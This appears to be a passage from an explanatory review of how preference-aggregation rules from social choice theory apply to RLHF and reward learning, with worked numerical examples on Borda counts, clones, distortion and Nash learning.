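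Conitzer and colleagues leave open the choice of W, the rule that combines the ratings, and this choice can change which reply ranks higher. If three profiles rate one reply 10, 10 and 1 and another 6, 6 and 6, the first ranks higher under a sum, by 21 to 18, but the second ranks higher under a rule that compares the lowest ratings. A weighted sum is a good choice of W, so this proposal can be utilitarian. The weights can also be unequal. This would violate anonymity, but Conitzer and colleagues suggest that experienced evaluators might deserve more influence, and that evaluators who copy one another might deserve less.

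Neither Baum nor Conitzer and colleagues argue against Harsanyi. Conitzer and colleagues do not name him in the body of their paper, and Baum cites him only on idealised preferences, meaning what people would want after careful reflection. Both papers are aimed at developers who aggregate without noticing or without thinking about how. A developer who adds up predicted ratings still needs a common scale for them, just as with Harsanyi's theorem.

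The last group of proposals replaces reinforcement learning with simulated collective decisions. The developer uses the predicted ratings to hold a simulated vote among candidate replies, then trains the system to imitate the winner. The vote could also select several replies, which the system would present as a list of typical answers. A more radical version skips this training and holds a vote each time someone asks the system a question. With 20 candidate replies and 500 simulated evaluators, that would take 10,000 predicted ratings per question. This version would let a developer change the voting rule without retraining the system, but the results would depend on how well the simulated evaluators match real people.

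### Near-duplicate replies

Conitzer and colleagues also ask which standards from voting theory matter most for AI. One is independence of clones, which means that adding a near-copy of an option should not change whether some other option wins. In their example, 52% of a group prefer a Chinese restaurant and 48% an Indian one. Then someone lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options. Its supporters split evenly between the floors, so each gets 26%. Under plurality voting, where only first choices count, the Indian restaurant wins with 48%.

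A language model can easily produce ten versions of the same answer. Such copies can also change the winner under the Borda count, which standard reward learning resembles. With the 23 voters, C beat B by 25 points to 24. If we add a copy of C and count each voter's tie between the two as half a point for each, B wins by 37 to 36.5, because most voters also prefer B to the copy.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that standard reward learning has this weakness. To fix it, they represent replies as points in a space where similar texts lie close together, and weight each reply by the share of the space that is nearer to it than to any other reply in the data. Each comparison counts in proportion to the product of its two replies' weights. For example, if the space is a square and three replies sit at its corners (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1), their weights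 are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third reply at (0.9,1) gives the pair a combined weight of 0.42, and the other weights fall only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. If all four replies counted equally, the pair would have half the total weight.

They tried this on descriptions of Paris. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of annotator, who valued food, art and romance to different degrees. With standard reward learning, romance had the highest average reward, but art overtook it once the data included extra near-copies. With the weights, the rewards for all three topics stayed about the same.

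Procaccia and colleagues present this as an illustration and draw no conclusion about how often near-copies cause problems. Their proof also assumes many comparisons of each pair of replies, whereas in real data a reply may appear in only one comparison. Halpern and colleagues note that the guarantee also depends on the chosen measure of similarity. For example, "Take these tablets with food" and "do not take these tablets with food" share nearly all their words. If the measure places them close together, opposite advice counts as near-copies, which violates the proof's assumption that people value nearby replies similarly.

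A developer might instead switch to a voting rule that ignores perfect copies. But *Independence of Approximate Clones* (2026) shows that, with four or more candidates, none of the rules it studies keeps this property in general when the copies are only approximate. A sum of known utilities avoids this problem. The paper's result is consistent with that of Procaccia and colleagues, whose method uses the text of the replies as well as people's preferences. They also guarantee only that rewards change little, so two replies with almost equal rewards could still switch order.

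### Strategic ratings

Sums are more vulnerable when people exaggerate. In another of Conitzer and colleagues' examples, three evaluators would honestly rate a reply 3, 6 and 6 out of 10, for a mean of 5. The first evaluator guesses what the others will say and reports 0, which pulls the mean down to 4, closer to their honest rating of 3. The median, the middle rating, is 6 either way. If the developer uses the median, people who care only about bringing the collective rating closer to their own can never gain by lying.

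The mean here is an equal-weight sum divided by three, so the example counts against adding up reported ratings. But the median resists exaggeration because it ignores how far away the extreme ratings are, so it is still 6 even if the first evaluator's 0 is sincere and the reply would do that person serious harm. Every reasonable voting rule sometimes rewards insincere votes, though how much this matters probably depends on who is rating. Contractors who label replies for a wage have little to gain from rating insincerely, while activists in a public consultation on an AI system's political answers might have a great deal to gain.

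### Combining people and combining moral theories

Conitzer and colleagues mention that the "voters" need not be people. One could rank a system's replies according to each of several ethical principles and then combine the rankings. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (2025), Kevin Baum (not the Baum of the three decisions) and Marija Slavkovik explain why this is a different problem from combining people's preferences. They use "social aggregation" for combining different people's preferences or judgments, and "moral aggregation" for weighing the considerations that bear on a single decision.

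Their example is a content moderation system that must decide whether to remove the "Napalm Girl" photograph from the Vietnam War. Removing it protects the dignity of a naked child, while leaving it up preserves a historical document and public access to it. The choice of decision rule matters here even before anyone is asked for an opinion. If the system counts the points in favour, leaving the photograph up wins by two to one, but if any serious objection acts as a veto, neither option is permissible.

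A system may also be unsure which moral theory is right. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik describe a rule that multiplies each theory's value for an option by the probability that the theory is correct, then adds the results. As a made-up example, suppose the system assigns a 60% probability to a theory that values leaving the picture up at 2 and removing it at −2, and 40% to a theory that values leaving it up at −4 and removing it at 4. Leaving it up scores 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.4 and removing it scores 0.4, so the system removes it.

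This formula resembles Harsanyi's weighted sum and also needs a common scale, but its weights are the probabilities that each theory is true, not people's shares of influence. A developer who finds that 60% of users want to keep the picture and enters 0.6 into the formula has assumed that the probability of a moral view being right equals the share of people who hold it.

Kevin Baum and Slavkovik side with Seth Baum against Conitzer and colleagues, arguing that social aggregation relocates moral choices rather than removing them. They are right that these choices remain, but the disagreement is smaller than they suggest. Conitzer and colleagues never say that aggregation is neutral, and they explicitly leave open whether democratic norms such as anonymity should apply to AI.

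A more practical difference concerns which decisions to aggregate. Baum and Slavkovik give the example of someone who considers nudity wrong and wants their own phone to block it. Combining all users' views into one standard would override this person on a matter that mainly concerns them. In 1970, Amartya Sen proposed that a collective should leave some such matters to individuals, and proved that this can conflict with respecting unanimous preferences. A personal setting is usually enough for a phone filter, but it would not settle how a self-driving car should treat pedestrians, who have no access to the car's settings.

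## What pairwise feedback allows each approach to achieve

When people have to share one system, a developer can try to maximise their average utility or adopt a voting rule. But standard reward learning from pairwise comparisons follows a voting rule even when the developer's aim is average utility.

### Why reward learning follows the Borda count

Halpern and colleagues' short proof assumes enough data to know how often each reply beats each of the others, and a reward model that can give any reply any reward. Training adjusts the rewards until the Bradley-Terry formula fits the data as well as possible. At that point, each reply's predicted average win rate equals its actual one, because if a reply won more often than predicted, raising its reward would improve the fit. The predicted win rate rises with the reward, so replies that win more often must have higher rewards. A reply's average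 win rate is its Borda score on a different scale, so the rewards rank replies exactly as the Borda count does.

With the 23 voters, the fitted rewards are 0.12 for C, 0.06 for B and −0.17 for A. C ranks first even though most of them prefer B. This method favours replies that do reasonably well against many others. That helps compromises but, according to critics of the Borda count, also helps bland options.

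Before training, many developers replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues point out that training then follows another voting rule, Copeland, which counts how many rivals each option beats. Copeland produces a three-way tie for the 23 voters.

### Strong preferences that comparisons miss

A reply can win most of its comparisons and still have low average utility. In an example from Aouad and colleagues, people choose between a new option and a fallback that is worth 0 to everyone. The new option is worth 1 to 70% of people and −M to the other 30%. If M is 3, its average utility is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so a utilitarian would keep the fallback. But under the Bradley-Terry model, the first group picks the new option 73% of the time and the second group picks it 5% of the time. The new option therefore wins about 53% of comparisons and gets a positive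 reward.

Raising M hardly changes this. If M is 100, the average utility is −29.3 and the new option still wins 51% of the time, because the second group was already choosing the fallback almost every time. Aouad and colleagues show that standard training in effect gives less weight to more decisive people. When the feature differences between replies follow a normal distribution, each person's weight is the average variance of their choices. That variance is 0.25 for a choice made at random and 0.05 for one that goes the same way 95% of the time.

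No other method could reliably correct this error from the same data. If everyone instead valued the new option at 0.104, it would again win 53% of comparisons, but its average utility would be positive. If each person makes one comparison, this population and the earlier one produce the same data, however many people take part. This happens because the probability of choosing an option is not linear in its utility. If it were, as Halpern and colleagues explain, the vote share would show which option had the higher average utility.

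### How much average utility a method can lose

The distortion of a method is the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility the method delivers. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate it for utilities between 0 and 1. They multiply the utility difference in the Bradley-Terry formula by a factor β, which sets how sharply choices follow that difference. This β describes people's choices, unlike the earlier β for the strength of optimisation. If people pick a worthless reply over a perfect one 1% of the time, β is about 4.6.

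Some distortion is unavoidable. At β = 4.6, suppose 19% of people value one special reply at 1 and all others at 0, while 81% value the special reply at 0 and the others at 0.1. The special reply's average utility is 0.19, and each other reply's is about 0.08. Yet every reply wins about half its comparisons, so the data don't show which one is special. With many replies, any method will usually pick one of the others, whose average utility is lower by a factor of about 2.3. Gölz and colleagues prove that with one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below about β/2 when β is large. At β = 4.6, the exact limit is 2.34.

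Nash learning from human feedback attains this limit. It skips the reward and trains a model whose replies win at least half the time, on average, against those of any rival model. For a single prompt, the result is a maximal lottery, a voting rule that assigns probabilities to the options so that no other assignment would beat it on average. With the 23 voters, the probabilities are 27% for A, 64% for B and 9% for C, so C, the Borda winner, is the least likely choice. An option that beats every other head to head gets 100%.

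The proof uses average utilities to bound win rates. At β = 4.6, the rate at which x beats y is at most one half plus 1.15 times x's average utility minus 0.49 times y's. Nash learning's model wins at least half the time against any rival, including the model with the highest average utility. So 1.15 times the Nash model's average utility must be at least 0.49 times the highest, which guarantees it at least 43% of the highest.

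RLHF has a distortion of at least about β when β is large. Gölz and colleagues could only show that it was at most of order β². Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, lowered this upper limit to about β for the Borda count, which is 4.69 when β = 4.6. At that β, the Borda count guarantees 21% of the best average utility, about half of what Nash learning guarantees.

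RLHF can do far worse when developers limit how far the model may drift from the base model. Suppose 4% of people value reply Y at 1 and replies X and Z at 0, while 96% value Z at 1, X at 0.22 and Y at 0. If nearly all comparisons involve Z, the rewards of X and Y depend on how often each beats Z. Y does so 4.9% of the time and X 4.6%, so Y gets the higher reward, even though X has five times Y's average utility and would win 70% of direct comparisons between them. If the base model almost never produces Z, the drift limit keeps Z rare, and training favours Y over X. In a similar example with β = 10, the ratio of average utilities is 500. Gölz and colleagues prove that this ratio grows exponentially with β and is unbounded under some ways of choosing which pairs to compare. Nash learning's bound holds in all these cases.

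A voting rule therefore offers the best worst-case guarantee for a utilitarian who has only this kind of data. It is unclear whether ordinary RLHF often falls as far behind as it does in these examples. Gölz and colleagues leave open how it performs when people compare replies from the base model itself, which is closer to common practice. Nash learning also wrongly picks the new option in the two-type example, because that option wins 53% of comparisons. If we rescale the utilities in that example from 0 to 1, the new option averages 0.23 and the fallback 0.30, a loss well within the guarantee.

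### The sign estimator

A method can do better than these worst cases if people's preferences have a convenient structure. Aouad and colleagues propose a sign estimator, which changes only how training scores the reward model. The standard score depends on both whether each prediction is correct and how confident it is. The sign estimator's score is the number of choices predicted correctly, so maximizing it favors reward models that agree with the majority on every pair.

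They justify this by assuming symmetry, meaning that deviations from average utility are equally common in opposite directions. If two replies have the same average utility, these deviations cancel out and each reply wins half the time. If one has a higher average, it wins more than half the time, so majority choice and average utility agree. A standard economic model, in which tastes follow a normal distribution, satisfies this assumption. The two-type example does not, since 70% of people are 1.2 above the average and 30% are 2.8 below it. The sign estimator therefore chooses the new option too.

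Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated people. For each one, they gave OpenAI's GPT-4o mini a summary of a real American's survey answers and asked how likely that person was to prefer one reply to another, across 43,834 pairs. They estimated each simulated person's utilities from these probabilities, then checked how well standard training and the sign estimator recovered the average utilities from individual choices. The angle between the learned and true feature weights was 63° with standard training and 41° with the sign estimator, where 0° would be perfect. The learned reward disagreed with average utility on 12% of pairs with standard training and 8% with the sign estimator. These shares rose to 18% and 11% when the researchers exaggerated the differences between people.

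The simulated preferences did not satisfy the symmetry assumption, so the method seems to work despite some asymmetry. But on average, two simulated people differed by only about 10 percentage points in how likely they were to prefer a reply. A policy that mildly pleases most people and badly hurts a few would be a harder test.

### Reward models that override unanimity

Both traditions assume some form of unanimity, and the Borda count satisfies it. But real reward models are restricted because they calculate rewards from features of the text, which lets them score replies nobody has compared. Halpern and colleagues report a proof by Luise Ge and coauthors that such a model can rank x below y when every annotator prefers x to y, even with complete data.

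Suppose the model can only add up detail and courtesy with fixed weights. Suppose also that 90% of people want as much detail as possible, 10% want as little as possible, and everyone cares slightly about courtesy.

| Reply | Detail | Courtesy | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0.1 | −0.12 |
| Q | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R | 1 | −1 | 1.5 |
| T | 10 | 0 | 2.9 |

Everyone prefers P to Q, because P is more courteous and equally detailed. R and T each beat both of them 90% of the time, although R has only a tenth of T's detail. The model fits R's success best by giving courtesy a weight of −1.21 and detail a weight of 0.29, which ranks P below Q.

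Ge and coauthors' result shows that this can happen but does not show that it is common. Developers often train the features as well as the weights, which gives the model more freedom, but Halpern and colleagues cite a later proof that the problem extends to richer reward models. Neither a utilitarian nor a voting theorist would defend such a ranking, so changing the aggregation rule is not enough if the model cannot represent the rule's results.

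### Asking each person more than once

A second comparison from each person can distinguish populations that look the same after one, such as the two that both chose the new option 53% of the time. If everyone answers the same question twice and their errors are independent, 70% of the two-type population give the same answer both times, compared with 50% of the population where everyone values the option at 0.104.

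Halpern and colleagues describe more general results in which, under certain assumptions, two comparisons per person reveal the whole distribution of preferences. A developer could then maximise average utility, Nash welfare or any other measure. Asking people to choose the best of three replies gives similar information, and the time they take to answer may indicate how strongly they feel. However, people may remember their earlier answer to a repeated question, so their answers are probably not independent.

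The developer must also record who made each choice and have enough data to use those records. In Aouad and colleagues' simulations, a method that used the records to sort people into two, three or five groups still did worse than the sign estimator, which ignored the records.

### Choosing a model by its effects on people

If a developer does know individual preferences, Wojtowicz and colleagues offer a way to compare aggregation rules directly. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of features. They summarise a model by its impact, a list of how much of each feature its choices deliver on average, relative to choosing at random. A person's welfare is the sum of these amounts, each multiplied by that person's weight for that feature. The possible impacts form a convex shape with flat sides, so maximising a weighted sum of welfare is a linear optimisation problem.

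Suppose a model faces two equally common questions, each with two possible replies. On the first question, Alice gains 3 and Bob loses 2 if the model gives reply x rather than y. On the second, both gain 1 from the same reply, which the model always gives.

| Rule | Chance of x | Alice's welfare | Bob's welfare | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 100% | 1.00 | −0.25 | 0.75 |
| Highest total with nobody below 0 | 75% | 0.63 | 0 | 0.63 |
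| Random dictatorship | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The second rule, random dictatorship, limits harm, which here means doing worse than under random choice. It picks a person at random and does what that person wants. It is strategyproof, meaning nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences, because a false report does not change anyone's chance of being picked. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a single model can reproduce the rule's average effects, or come arbitrarily close. But the rule's worst-case distortion is unbounded, since it may follow the mild wishes of a large majority when a few people have far more at stake.

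If people always pick the reply they like better and each has the same influence on every question, RLHF on pooled feedback has the same expected effect on each person's welfare as random dictatorship. When choices are noisy, people can gain by acting more certain than they are.

Wojtowicz and colleagues applied these rules to real choices about kidney allocation, charitable food distribution, trolley problems and language model replies. Some of the 2,387 annotators in the language model dataset fared worse than under random choice, whether the model maximised average welfare, used pooled RLHF or followed random dictatorship. Limits on harm prevented this but lowered average welfare, and tighter limits lowered it further. Most of the loss came from protecting a small number of people.

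Random dictatorship lost only a limited part of the best possible welfare in the four datasets, and it lost less where majorities were larger. People in the trolley and language model data disagreed about what they wanted, while people in the kidney and food data differed mainly in the strength of their preferences. These results make the unbounded worst case less worrying for such applications, but the researchers calculated welfare from fitted preferences, not observed outcomes.

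### Proportional influence and other kinds of welfare

Some developers may not want to maximise average utility. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that if 51% of people prefer one of two replies, RLHF and Nash learning without a drift limit will always produce that reply. They instead want each reply's probability to be at least some fixed fraction of the share of people who rank it first. They also want a limit, based on a group's size, on how much the group can gain by misreporting its preferences.

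Random dictatorship meets both conditions, but the number of people who rank each reply first cannot be determined from pooled comparisons. Everyone who ranks a reply first also votes for it in every comparison, so its lowest vote count is an upper limit on its first-place rankings. For the 23 voters, the limits are 8 for A, 11 for B and 10 for C, while the true numbers are 8, 9 and 6. Kim and colleagues work out which shares are consistent with the comparisons and design a policy to follow them approximately.

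This protects minorities from losing every time, and it suits matters of taste such as writing style. It is less attractive when a minority is wrong. For example, a model should not give dangerous medical advice 10% of the time because 10% of people prefer it. Kim and colleagues' method lets the developer shift the policy towards an option that beats every other option, if there is one.

In *Optimal Voting*, Armstrong and Mattei (2026) ask which voting rule gives the highest welfare on average, rather than in the worst case. They consider several kinds of welfare, including the utilitarian average and Nash welfare. When there are many voters, the best rule for either of these two gives each option points based on its place in each person's ranking. The points for a place equal the expected utility of an option in that place for the utilitarian average, and the expected logarithm of that utility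 for Nash welfare.

With three options and utilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the utilitarian points are equivalent to 1, 0.5 and 0, which is the Borda count. The Nash points are equivalent to 1, 0.67 and 0, which penalise last places more. C wins among the 23 voters under both methods, but its lead over B grows from 0.5 to 1.7 points under Nash because fewer voters rank C last than rank B last. These point values assume that voters' utilities are drawn independently from the same distribution and that no option is expected in advance to be better than the others. The second assumption is doubtful for language models, since some replies are worse than others.

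To use the Nash points, developers also need to know how often each reply comes second. Pairwise win rates do not determine this in general, but full rankings do. Ouyang and colleagues collected full rankings, then split them into pairs to train their reward model.
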